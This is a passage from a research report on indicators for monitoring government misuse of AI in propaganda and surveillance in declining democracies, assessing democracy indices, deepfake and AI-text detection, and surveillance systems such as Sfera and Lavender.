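Researchers have also tried to predict decline before it shows up in the scores. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) estimated each country's chance of dropping at least one step within two years on V-Dem's four-step regime scale (liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy, closed autocracy). It combined several machine-learning models and tested them on years they had not trained on. A successor, the *Democratic Space Barometer* (Beger, Morgan and Maxwell, 2020), made separate forecasts for six areas of democratic life, including information.

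Two-year forecasts suit the problem far better than episode labels because they look forward. But few countries step down the scale in any given year, so a model can rank countries much better than chance and still be wrong about most of those it places at highest risk. The forecasts also predict only changes in regime type, and a government can go from level 1 to level 4 on the media track over ten years while remaining an electoral autocracy.

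V-Dem's Watchlist is simpler than these models, and the 2026 report allows a rough check on it. Four of the ten new cases had been on the list a year earlier, and two more were near misses. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't account for false alarms, and a list of every country would have caught all ten. The failures are more informative. Kuwait and the United States had the two largest falls of 2025 among the new cases, and neither was even a near miss. Because the list consists of countries close to a threshold, it will tend to catch gradual declines but miss sudden ones. For AI misuse, missing the sudden declines is probably worse, because a new government that moves quickly against the courts has no obvious reason to move slowly on surveillance.

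### The dispute over expert bias

All of this assumes that experts judge today's governments by the same standard they used ten years ago. Little and Meng challenged that assumption in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected measures that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade, whereas expert ratings showed a decline. One explanation they offered was that experts had grown more pessimistic, perhaps because so many people were talking about democratic decline. They argued that the existing evidence did not establish a global decline, but they did not rule out backsliding that only human judgement can detect.

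In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem that countable events miss much of what modern backsliders do. A ruling party that has bought up the television stations can still lose an election, and election results don't show whether a party won fairly or by intimidating the electoral commission. The researchers also tested whether rising pessimism among experts could explain V-Dem's trend, and found little support for this.

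The charge that experts have become stricter over time is hard to dismiss outright because of how V-Dem's model works. The model corrects for an expert who is stricter than the others by comparing their ratings. If all the experts became stricter at the same pace, it would record the change as a decline in democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that the only personal trait consistently linked to an expert's ratings is where they come from, with experts harsher on their own countries. That finding concerns differences between experts at one time, so it doesn't show whether they have all moved together. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights scores, but this is weak evidence against a shared shift because Freedom House also relies on expert judgement and could have the same drift.

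The invented countries in the vignettes offer a better test, because their descriptions don't change over time. If experts in 2026 rated the same descriptions as less democratic than experts did in 2016, that would be strong evidence for Little and Meng's pessimism theory. Similar or higher ratings would seriously weaken it.

The dispute is about the world average, so it matters less for choosing which countries to watch. If general pessimism among experts lowered every country's score by 0.02, the global trend would change but the ranking would barely move. The digital items are more vulnerable to this kind of bias. AI fakes have had heavy press coverage in many countries since 2023, and an expert who reads about them every week may mark down a government that has done nothing new.

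In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann point out that V-Dem's experts give their scores without recording the facts behind them. When a country's score on false information falls from 3 to 2, outsiders can't tell whether that reflects a forged video, a new troll farm or a change in the experts' mood. They propose having language models draft a referenced summary of events for each country, year and item, which the experts would then check and rank. If that works, each annual score would come with a list of events that a monitor could check and date.

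### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom already works more like that. According to its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, analysts score each country on 21 fixed questions. Five cover obstacles to access (up to 25 points), eight cover limits on content (35 points) and eight cover violations of users' rights (40 points). A score of 100 would mean a completely free internet. One question asks whether the government or other powerful actors manipulate online information for political ends, and another asks whether state surveillance of the internet intrudes on privacy. Together those two carry only 10 of the 100 points, so the total score is nearly as blunt as V-Dem's. The written country reports are more useful to a monitor because they describe particular events and cite sources for them.

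Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* scores also arrive late, because each edition covers a year that ends in May and usually comes out in the autumn. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) records Kenya as having the year's steepest decline, after the authorities responded to the tax protests of June 2024 by cutting internet connections for around seven hours and arresting hundreds of people. It appeared in November 2025, 17 months after the protests. Newspapers had covered the shutdown at the time. The survey adds a consistent judgement of how serious it was, which helps in testing indicators afterwards but comes too late to raise an alarm.

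A fall in the total score is also too common to narrow the list of countries much. In that edition, 27 of 72 countries declined and 17 improved. Even if every case of misuse occurred in those 27 countries, a monitor would still have a long list to check.

The bigger problem now is that *Freedom on the Net* cut its coverage from 72 countries to 38 in the 2026 edition. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) reported that the US freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 had ended more than 80% of Freedom House's programmes and affected *Freedom on the Net*. The freeze may not fully explain the smaller list, but anyone comparing the two editions has to use only the countries in both. For the 34 that dropped out, the consistent record ends in May 2025, so anyone who starts monitoring them now will need to build a baseline from local fact-checkers and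 court records.

### An index built for AI: the CORDA pilot

One pilot index, CORDA, does include AI. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* (Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to AI making democratic decline worse. CORDA measures five drivers (economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarization) using 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of a democracy. Denmark scores as the least vulnerable, at 86.2, and China as the most vulnerable, at 28.6.

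The team published its stress tests, which many index-makers don't do. The ranking changed little under nearly every alternative the team tried for filling gaps, rescaling and weighting, but it was sensitive to the method of averaging. New Zealand ranks 10th of 27 with an ordinary average of the five driver scores and 19th with a geometric average, which is the fifth root of their product.

Two invented countries show how the choice of average can change a ranking. One scores 90 on four drivers and 40 on polarization, and the other scores 78 on all five. The uneven country ranks higher on the ordinary average (80 to 78) but lower on the geometric average (about 76.5 to 78). Ordinary averaging lets strong institutions make up for severe polarization, which geometric averaging mostly prevents. Which method is right depends on how democracies fail. V-Dem faced the same choice with its electoral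 index and combined the two approaches, half multiplied and half added. Coppedge and colleagues report that other formulas give results that correlate with theirs at 0.94 to 0.99. But a correlation across all countries can stay very high while a single country moves a long way, and New Zealand moved a third of the length of the list.

Other choices limit what CORDA can show. Three-quarters of its indicators have nothing to do with AI. The team included them partly so that authoritarian states would lose more points than democracies with the same AI capability, so it is unsurprising that the top ten are all liberal democracies. The team made this choice because of a conversation with Sania about unpublished case studies, which suggested that weaker AI is enough to do harm where power is already concentrated. That is plausible, but it is a little hard to reconcile with the paper Sania and colleagues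 later published, which found features that enable abuse under both democratic and autocratic governments.

CORDA also does not penalize countries for missing data, because it scores each one on whatever indicators exist. The team say this was a practical decision, but it is a bad one for tracking state misuse of AI. A government that stopped publishing its surveillance budgets would no longer be scored on them and might look safer as a result.

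Snell and colleagues list surveillance, loyalty screening and the use of AI inside the executive branch as threats the framework doesn't yet cover. They describe the index as a measure of exposure, and nobody has compared its scores with what governments later did. For now, it can at most suggest which of the 27 countries to examine more closely.

### Choosing countries to watch

The indices can already supply a first list of countries to watch. It should include V-Dem's 44 declining countries and the Watchlist, and it should not drop a country just because V-Dem has. Of the 11 countries that left V-Dem's list in 2026, Nord and colleagues count only four as good news. In the others, such as Tanzania, the decline had levelled off at a lower point or hovered around the threshold. Russia and Türkiye are also off V-Dem's list because their declines ended in stable autocracy, but neither is a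 low risk for misuse of AI. A better rule, so far untested, would keep a country under watch until its score had recovered most of what it lost.

V-Dem's reports also give a rough yearly base rate for newly identified declines in democracy. V-Dem covers 179 countries, and its previous report listed 45 of them as already in decline. Of the remaining 134, ten joined the list in 2026, or about 7%. This rate is useful for judging a forecast of backsliding, but it doesn't measure how often governments escalate their misuse of AI. Estimating that requires counting escalations on the misuse scale, country by country.

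Democracy indices don't help to date an escalation. Even if all five of V-Dem's experts for the country heard about the invented video of 4 March, its forged promise to close one town's hospital would probably not change anyone's answer, because the item on false information measures how many key political issues the government lies about. If it did, the change would appear the following March as a slightly lower number for the whole year, with no reason given. A monitor who wants the date has to find the video, the company register and the people who checked the file.

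## Indicators in AI media from governments and ruling parties

AI-generated political videos are often easy to find, but it is hard to tell which ones are signs of escalating state misuse. Parties in many countries now routinely make AI media, and much of it comes from parties that hold no power.

The best count comes from the United States, where the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began listing AI-made or AI-altered campaign ads during the 2026 midterm elections. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported at least $19.7 million in spending on them by late May, about 1% of all advertising in congressional and governors' races. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. By 11 October there were 220 ads and $137 million, according to Solender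 (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads that year. Part of the rise may come from a wider search, because in May the project looked mainly for deepfakes, labelled ads and press reports, and by September it was also looking for other AI visuals.

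V-Dem lists the United States among the declining countries, so these figures can't show that AI campaign media is common in healthy democracies, but other evidence suggests that it is. In Spain, the conservative Popular Party, then in opposition, posted an AI video of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez bare-chested on a beach called "Corruption Island", according to Dawn's *Spanish advertisement angers Dominican Republic* (2025). A study for the Catalan government found malicious use of AI in elections in almost half of the world's countries between 2023 and 2026, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. V-Dem's 44 declining countries are only about a quarter of the world's states, so even if the Catalan study counted all 44, roughly half the countries it counted would not be in decline.

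This limits what a monitor can learn just from knowing that a party used a deepfake. Suppose deepfakes appeared before every escalation and also in 45% of the countries where none followed. They would be about 2.2 times as common before escalation as otherwise (the likelihood ratio). If 10% of countries escalated in a year (an invented figure), news of a deepfake would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of escalation from 10% to only about 20%. A useful indicator has to be something that parties seldom do in countries where no escalation follows.

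### Persuasion without deception

Much AI propaganda makes no attempt to deceive, as Daepp and colleagues learned from 55 interviews with 72 people. They visited Taiwan around its January 2024 election and India just after its vote that June. Fact-checkers and journalists in both places had prepared for forged recordings of candidates but had seen few. An Indian technology reporter said campaigns were using deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes.

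Indian creators described legal and reputational risks that deterred them from deception. The founder of one AI company stopped making deepfakes after a scandal over a fake video of an actress, and later put a visible watermark on his work. The head of a marketing firm said that he met his clients every day and would get no more work if they caught him doing something shady. These risks deter people with a reputation to protect, but not anonymous accounts or operators abroad. A ruling party that wants to deceive therefore has a reason to use accounts other than its own, and a monitor who reads only official accounts will see the milder part of what it does.

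The Taiwanese interviewees worried more about the volume of posts than about lies. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared the flood of posts before an election to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by sending it too many requests. One technique is "AIPasta", which uses a model to reword a single message many times so that it looks like many people's opinion. A burst of AIPasta followed a government alert in which a translation error turned a satellite overflight into a missile launch. Even if every post were true, readers would be wrong about how many people were speaking. If a government's proxies did this to its own citizens, it would count as media level 2.

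The fieldwork ended in June 2024, before today's video tools existed, so the finding that deepfakes were few may already be out of date, though the motives for avoiding them probably still apply. Creators also have some reason to sound scrupulous when they describe their own conduct to researchers.

A government's covert use of AI media to deceive its own citizens belongs on the list of indicators because even one case shows that it is willing to deceive them, whether or not the deception worked. Researchers disagree about how well online manipulation deceives its targets (Daepp et al.), so a monitor should not rank an indicator highly just because the practice behind it sounds powerful.

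### Seven media indicators

Each indicator below counts only material that does not itself change the country's level, such as an obvious joke or a post from a page with no proven tie to the government. Otherwise, the forecasts would be circular. The numbers in the table are guesses to be corrected after a trial.

| Indicator | What to collect | How often | What counts as a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
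| Public money or official accounts | Posts from a fixed list of official accounts; publicity contracts; platforms' advertising archives | Posts weekly, contracts monthly | AI media, however obvious, that praises the ruling party or attacks a critic, on an official account or a public budget |
| Invented words for named opponents | Ruling-party posts and ads; fact-checkers' findings | Weekly, and daily in the eight weeks before a vote | Two items in 90 days that stay below level 3 |
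| Missing labels | All AI media found from the ruling party and from the opposition | Monthly | The ruling party drops labels that the law requires or that it used before, while its rivals keep theirs |
| The same material across friendly outlets | Text, images and posting times from about 40 friendly and 40 independent outlets | Weekly | One AI item or claim in three friendly outlets within 24 hours, with no public source and no independent outlet carrying it |
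| Paid reach against platform rules | Advertising archives; platforms' removal notices | Weekly | A second breach within 90 days of the platform removing the first |
| Use after a court ruling | Decisions of courts and election authorities; the publisher's accounts | 1, 7 and 30 days after each ruling | The item or a near copy is still online, or back, after the deadline |
| Use outside election periods | Monthly counts for the government's side and the opposition's | Monthly | Six months or more from any national vote, the government's side still produces over half of its campaign peak |

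**Public money** often leaves records. Axios' *2025's big ad spender* (2025) used a contract form to trace up to $200 million that the US Department of Homeland Security had set aside for advertising by two firms, and Google's data to show where the ads ran. The department had skipped the usual bidding, citing "unusual and compelling urgency". The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) records $3.5 million of government ads promoting the Trump administration. Neither report suggests that AI made the ads, but the method Axios used would also work for AI-made ads.

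Governments have to advertise, if only to tell people about vaccines and tax deadlines, so advertising alone is a poor indicator of misuse. US law offers a test that monitors can apply in any country. According to *Propaganda* (2025), an attack by Democratic Senator Schiff's office on banners of President Trump, agencies may pay for ordinary public information, but past findings of misspent publicity money have concerned self-aggrandizement, purely partisan material or covert propaganda.

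Posts from official accounts trigger this indicator more easily than budgets do. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the White House's digital team posts AI-generated material that praises Trump and attacks his critics. Such posts are level 1 when they are obviously AI-generated and carry the government's own name. Many governments will soon make similar material, so a monitor will probably learn more from an official account's first such post than from its fiftieth.

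**Words falsely attributed to opponents** often start as a joke. Solender describes an ad from the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, a Texas Republican, in which an AI version of Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, scrawls in a Bible with a crayon and says that God was non-binary. Few viewers would take it for a real recording, but the same tools could produce a believable confession. This indicator relies on an untested guess that such jokes make forgery easier to try by getting audiences and staff used to invented quotes.

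Challengers do this as readily as incumbents. In an ad by Stacy Garrity, who was running against Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, an AI version of him boasts about data centres and admits that AI made the ad. Coders should ask only whether the person said or did what the ad shows. A group called Front Line Action showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card, and defended the ad as grounded in his public statements and documented reporting. That may be a reasonable defence of the ad's political argument, but the scene it showed never happened.

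Sometimes nobody knows who made an item. IBERIFIER's *Fake political endorsements, immigration and artificial intelligence shape disinformation* lists manipulated statements falsely attributed to candidates among the main problems in Portugal's January 2026 presidential election. A monitor should log such items but not count them until someone identifies the publisher.

**Missing labels** are too common to be a strong indicator on their own. In the Wesleyan Media Project's September list, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because the project found the ads partly by searching for disclaimers, which finds only labelled ads.

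The law also varies by place. By Solender's count, four US states prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure, while no federal law covers the subject. Ads attributing invented beauty treatments to Jon Ossoff, Georgia's Democratic senator, had no label, and Georgia did not require one. In Minnesota, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, a label would not make an unauthorised deepfake lawful if its maker meant to injure the candidate or sway the vote. The indicator therefore tracks changes in the ruling party's own labelling practice, measured against the opposition's, so it will miss a government that has never labelled anything.

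**Shared material** has become harder to spot. Searching for identical sentences used to find copied text easily, but it misses AIPasta, which is the same message reworded by AI. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that people hired to push a hashtag use ChatGPT to vary their posts because fact-checkers otherwise notice the spam. Monitors therefore have to compare claims, images and timing rather than wording. Consultants also tailor videos to viewers' caste and occupation, so a monitor using one account sees only one version.

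Friendly outlets may run matching material for innocent reasons, such as using the same news agency or ministry press release. The sample includes independent outlets to catch this, since they would normally carry the agency story too. It is harder to rule out that two pages with identical videos merely share a contractor. One interviewee hired an operation to post comments for her, then found that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

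**Paid reach** matters because buying an ad is a deliberate choice, while a free post may spread by accident. A first breach may still be a clerical mistake, such as an unticked disclosure box, but a party that buys the same kind of ad after the platform has removed one can't easily claim ignorance.

The count of party ads that breach a platform's rule depends on the platform, which writes the rule, enforces it and owns the archive. If the platform bans political advertising, the count jumps even though the party's behavior hasn't changed, and if it closes the archive, the count falls to zero. Monitors should record the date of every rule change and start a new series from that date. They should also check who paid for each ad, because an opponent can buy an embarrassing one in the government's name.

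**Use after a court ruling** will be the least common of these indicators and perhaps the most informative. A party that ignores an order to take down a forged video is testing whether the court can enforce its rulings as well as whether the forgery works. The Spanish Popular Party removed its beach video without a court order, after complaints from the Dominican Republic, where the video was set.

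A false positive can occur when an appeal suspends the takedown order or when private users keep sharing videos that the party has deleted. Judges loyal to the government may order only the opposition's videos down, which makes the ruling party's clean record meaningless. Monitors should publish that record next to the number of complaints that the courts refused to hear.

**Use outside election periods** identifies governments that treat AI attacks as a permanent tool. Campaign counts like Wesleyan's can't detect this, and WashU Law notes that many state laws apply only for a defined period near an election. A steady flow of attacks on journalists or judges a year before a vote has some purpose other than defeating a rival at the polls.

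But some countries are nearly always campaigning, because they hold regional votes, referendums and by-elections between national elections. AI media is also growing everywhere, so almost any month will show more of it than the last campaign did. The monitor needs the opposition's output for the same months as a comparison. If both sides have tripled their production, the cause is probably cheaper tools rather than a change in the government.

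### How detection works and where it breaks

All seven indicators depend on knowing that AI made the item, and there are three main ways to find out.

The first is a provenance mark. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record to a file, listing how it was made and changed. Some generators hide a watermark in the pixels, sound or choice of words that special software can read. A valid mark is strong evidence, but its absence means almost nothing, because a screenshot loses the attached record, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and an operator who expects scrutiny will pick a model that adds neither. A mark may also record something trivial, such as a press officer using AI to brighten a dark photograph.

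The second is a classifier, a program trained to tell human work from machine work. Some text classifiers learn from pairs of human and AI passages, and others measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, note that paraphrasing, translation and unfamiliar subjects can make them fail, and that some wrongly flag certain groups of writers more than others. Image and video classifiers can also fail because compression removes fine detail and a new generator may leave traces that were not in the classifier's training data.

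Even a good classifier gives many false alarms when AI-made clips are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 2,000 clips from pro-government outlets and 100 of them are AI-made. A classifier that catches 90% of the AI-made clips and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones will flag 90 AI-made clips and 95 genuine ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. A monitor can use the flags to choose which clips to examine, but should never publish them as findings.

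The remaining method is human review. At the Wesleyan Media Project, coders flag ads that look AI-made, and the team then confirms them. The project also counts ads identified through disclaimers and news reports. It calls its total an undercount because AI can contribute to an ad in many ways that nobody notices.

Fact-checkers often rely on context before they turn to software. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she recognised a fake video of a US politician endorsing a Taiwanese party because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. This method works for major claims about famous people, but it would not work for a local candidate's invented promise to close a town's hospital, which nobody outside the town would have reported anyway. Taiwanese defenders also used to spot mainland Chinese operations by their mistakes in converting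 simplified characters to traditional ones, but AI now helps operators avoid these mistakes. Video is the hardest to check because most video platforms offer no reverse search for tracing a clip to its source.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and dismiss genuine recordings as fake. As forgeries become familiar, more people will believe a minister who is caught on a genuine recording and calls it fake. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that Americans are already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse.

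A monitor would check for marks first, use a classifier to rank what remains, and give the highest-ranked items to people who know the country. Their strongest evidence is usually the original footage or a witness who was in the room. Automated incident lists can help with the search. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in one such list, describes ads by the Republican senators' campaign committee. But AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the list's contents as its official view, so such an entry is a lead and not one of the two sources that a score requires. The best evidence is the records of the company whose model made the file, but outsiders don't have them.

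### AI writing in government documents

Text has an advantage over video as an indicator because governments publish a lot of it on a regular schedule. To measure how far officials had adopted language models, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, covering 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. The American sources included a US Army journal and the White House science office, and the Chinese ones included the internet regulator and the army's newspaper. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified each document passage by passage and scored the whole document from 0 (no AI text) to 1 (all AI text).

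In 2021, before ChatGPT, every source scored close to zero for AI writing. By 2026 the Chinese sources averaged 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and the American ones 0.05 (0.01 to 0.11). Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The Chinese internet regulator scored highest, at 0.13, followed by China's science ministry at 0.11, the US Army journal at 0.10 and the news pages of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at 0.08. The White House science office and the US government's official gazette showed no sign of AI writing. AI use in the United States was therefore concentrated further from policy-making than in China.

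The 2026 figures are fragile because every source counts equally in its country's average, however few documents it supplied. When collection stopped on 25 April, DARPA had supplied 13 documents and the White House science office five. Pangram's makers partly funded the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan chose the detector because independent tests had rated it the strongest commercial option, but those tests provide little evidence of how well it works on Chinese text.

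Even perfectly accurate scores would show adoption, not misuse. Among the few randomly chosen documents the study prints, one that scored 1.00 is a commentary on making phone payments and travel bookings easier for foreign visitors to China. Another, from the same regulator, announces the results of a contest for "positive energy" content online. It is closer to propaganda, but it scored 0.00, meaning the classifier found no AI in it. The score also can't distinguish a model that drafted a text from one that tidied it up, and it barely separates a one-party state from the United States, since the two intervals overlap almost completely.

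The method can still help a monitor decide where to look. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it monthly on a fixed set of sources, with the selection rules published beforehand, and treating a rise only as a reason to read a source more closely or search its procurement records. In a backsliding country, the set could include ministry press releases and the friendly outlets from the fourth indicator. If five of those outlets went from no AI use to heavy use in the same month, the likeliest explanation would be a shared supplier or instruction, and a reporter could investigate which it was.

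Anyone tracking government documents should save each one on the day it appears. China's science ministry keeps only material from late 2023 onward on its live site, so Atkinson and O'Bryan had to get all of its documents from the Internet Archive. One 2025 announcement was unrecoverable because the page and both files it linked to were gone from the ministry's site.

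## Indicators in state surveillance

Monitors can usually find propaganda because it has to reach people to work, but surveillance works even if its targets never notice it. To detect surveillance, monitors depend on the traces an agency leaves when it buys a system, connects it to other records and starts to use it. Some of these steps leave far more traces than others.

### Six stages from purchase to punishment

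The table gives one indicator for each stage. Like the media indicators, these are untested proposals. The misuse scale already counts a joined database as level 2 and use against protesters as level 3, so an indicator is useful only if it warns of a higher level than its own event already counts as.

| Stage | What counts as a positive | Warns of | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and tender | The police, interior ministry or an intelligence agency seeks a tool that searches people's posts, faces or movements, without competition or without an outside overseer | Level 2 | Usually good: budgets, tender notices, contract awards |
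| Joining of databases | An agency connects records that people supplied for another purpose, such as tax or passports, to a police search tool | Level 3 | Patchy: contractors' reports, privacy assessments |
| Wider search powers | New rules let more officers search, drop the need for a named suspect or renew a temporary power | Levels 2 and 3 | Good for laws, poor for internal instructions |
| Pilot at protests | Police bring the tool to a lawful demonstration, even if they look only for people wanted for crimes | Level 3 | Partial: police announcements, photographs, witnesses |
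| Routine use | A pilot runs past its end date, or reaches a third demonstration in a year, with no published results | Levels 3 and 4 | Poor: search logs that agencies keep to themselves |
| Cases in court | A prosecutor or immigration officer relies on a match or an AI summary in a case about political activity | Level 4 | Good where courts are open, but the tool's part may stay hidden |

Tenders for surveillance systems appear before agencies can use the systems. On 14 October 2026, ICE announced that it planned to buy, without competition, a single platform for live wiretaps, call records, email, financial records and social media data, with an AI assistant that agents could question in plain English. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) reports that ICE called the Nebraska firm Pen-Link the only company "reasonably available" and gave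 rivals 12 days to show otherwise in a one-page reply. The announcement counts as a positive under the tender indicator, but it is not evidence of misuse, since the buyer is ICE's criminal investigations branch and US investigators need a judge's order for a wiretap.

Joining databases attracts less notice, because it may need no new contract or launch. By August 2025, British police were secretly running face-recognition searches on passport and immigration databases on a "skyrocketing" scale, according to *Policing and Technology*, a page by the British campaign group Privacy International. Sometimes a law with another aim creates the connection. In April 2026, Türkiye's parliament passed a bill to keep children under 15 off social media by checking ages through the state's digital identity portal. The bill still lacked final approval a month later. Vesteinsson warns that it would tie every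 account to a real name, in a country where the authorities routinely arrest people for criticising the president.

Laws that widen search powers, such as Hungary's well-known 2025 law on face recognition, are easy to track. An internal instruction can widen searches just as far and never become public. Renewals are also an indicator, because a government can defend almost any power as temporary. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president gave a state-run company a one-year monopoly on international internet traffic, which makes the traffic easy to monitor. When the year ended, the authorities proposed an extension.

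Police can test a tool on any crowd, so they have no technical need to choose a demonstration. Choosing one is a worse sign if no law covers the use. In Colombia, the digital rights group Karisma said that no specific rules governed face recognition, profiling software or drones at protests, according to Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting*.

Routine use is the hardest stage to detect. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE began using a language translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025, but until July 2026, DHS's public list of AI uses showed it as not yet deployed.

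Court cases are visible, but they are too common to indicate AI misuse on their own. Freedom House found that people in at least 57 of 72 countries were arrested or imprisoned for online expression in the year to May 2025. A monitor therefore has to show that an AI tool identified the defendant, which is difficult because prosecutors usually present the offending post without mentioning the software that found it. Public records cover the middle of the surveillance process, where most misuse begins, less well than its start and end.

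### Six systems compared over ten stages

Sania and colleagues give the most detailed account of those middle stages. They chose surveillance and prediction systems that used AI and had enough public documentation in English:

- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras (United States), which a private firm supplies to police, businesses and neighbourhood associations
- Live face-recognition vans (United Kingdom), which 13 police forces use
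- SlimmeCheck (Netherlands), which the city of Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender (Israel), which the army used to propose human targets in Gaza
- The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP (China), which police use to monitor people in Xinjiang
- Sfera (Russia), a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro

They traced each one through ten stages, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, official statements and news investigations.

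One main finding is that police use data that people gave the state for ordinary reasons. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform draws on medical, utility and second-hand car records, most of them about the Uyghur minority. The region's cameras use advanced image analysis, but simple if-then rules determine whom the police detain. Monitors who wait for a government to buy a powerful model may therefore notice misuse too late.

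Sania and colleagues also found oversight that was mostly a formality. The Israeli army said that analysts checked Lavender's proposed targets against international law and its own rules. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds per target confirming that the person was male, although about one identification in ten was wrong. Police who use Flock must record why they search, but many entries are too vague to audit. In Britain, evaluators from the University of Essex found that officers in the vans had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate.

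Decentralized surveillance systems can escape control as easily as centralized ones. Few people can veto a centralized system, whereas control of Flock's license plate cameras is spread across many customers, and nobody can shut down the whole network. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the customers, including private citizens with no legal training, own the data. Federal agencies have obtained plate records through informal sharing that gets around state laws, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users.

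Sfera shows how a system can pass through all ten stages without an obvious moment of alarm:

| Stage | What happened with Sfera |
|---|---|
| Ideation | The city wanted to modernise the metro, and Sania and colleagues link no security crisis to the decision |
| Mandate | Officials presented it as a faster way for riders to pay |
| Procurement | Public bodies worked with private Russian developers |
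| Design | Developers trained the models partly on data from a phone app for exposing people's private details |
| Technical integration | The system draws on public service, local government and passport databases |
| Testing | Officials disclosed pilot results, but little is public about how they measured accuracy |
| Rollout | The operators began with a pilot |
| Oversight | A 2022 law on biometric data exempts police, intelligence and national security work |
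| Safeguards | Little is public, though Moscow officials had promised in 2021 not to share data from the city's service portal with police |
| Current state | The system is spreading to other regions, and by 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for protesting after it identified them |

Many Moscow residents who had protested before also reported being arrested ahead of large public holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest. On the misuse scale, the passport link is level 2 and the arrests are at least level 3.

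The tender indicator, as worded above, would have missed Sfera because the purchase was for a metro payment system, not a police force. Extending it to any public body that buys face recognition for crowded places would catch Sfera, but every purchase of face recognition gates for an airport would also trigger it. The indicators for joined databases and wider powers would both have been triggered, but it is unclear how early, because Sania and colleagues give no date for the first police search.

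### Why a shared feature is a weak warning

Both systems in autocracies had wide data integration, as did two of the four in democracies. Six systems are far too few to establish that the feature is generally twice as common in autocracies, and even that would be a modest difference.

Social media monitoring programmes also appear too common to be a strong indicator of escalation. Some years ago, Freedom House found them in at least 40 of the 65 countries it then covered, as Verdict reported. If every country about to escalate has such a programme and 60% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. Learning that a country has a programme would then raise the chance of escalation from the invented base rate of 10% used earlier to only about 16%.

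Governments that are not autocracies also use face recognition at protests. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) takes its examples of this from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom.

The indicators' features also appear in the United States and the United Kingdom, but V-Dem now lists both countries as declining, so the features may be early signs there rather than harmless. The Netherlands is a cleaner comparison. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias and the city's own data showed that the tool did worse than the existing process. But Sania and colleagues studied controversial systems and left the features that restrain misuse for later work, so they had no well-run systems for comparison.

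It would be better to score changes in how agencies use surveillance tools than whether they have them. One rule worth testing is to count a warning only when the same agency advances two stages within twelve months, for example by linking a tool to a database and then using it at a demonstration. A second is to record whether any outside body has ever stopped or changed a system, as has happened in Amsterdam but not in Moscow.

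### What language models change

Police have long filtered posts by keyword. A language model can follow an instruction in ordinary words, such as finding posts that mock a minister without naming him, in many languages. China is not a backsliding democracy, but requests from people apparently linked to its government show what officials want from such tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user who sought help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that was supposed to scan six platforms, including X and TikTok, for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content on behalf of a government client. The user did not run the monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used the tool.

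Summarising is better documented. DHS's tip-line model, which condenses reports from the public, also sorts and translates them, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*. Another ICE system, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS explains in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that officers otherwise spend a lot of time on hard-to-read records. ELITE also shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is, according to 404 Media findings reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir's surveillance tech allegedly fuels indiscriminate and violent ICE operations*. DHS mentions generative AI only for the address work, so the map and score may come from ordinary software.

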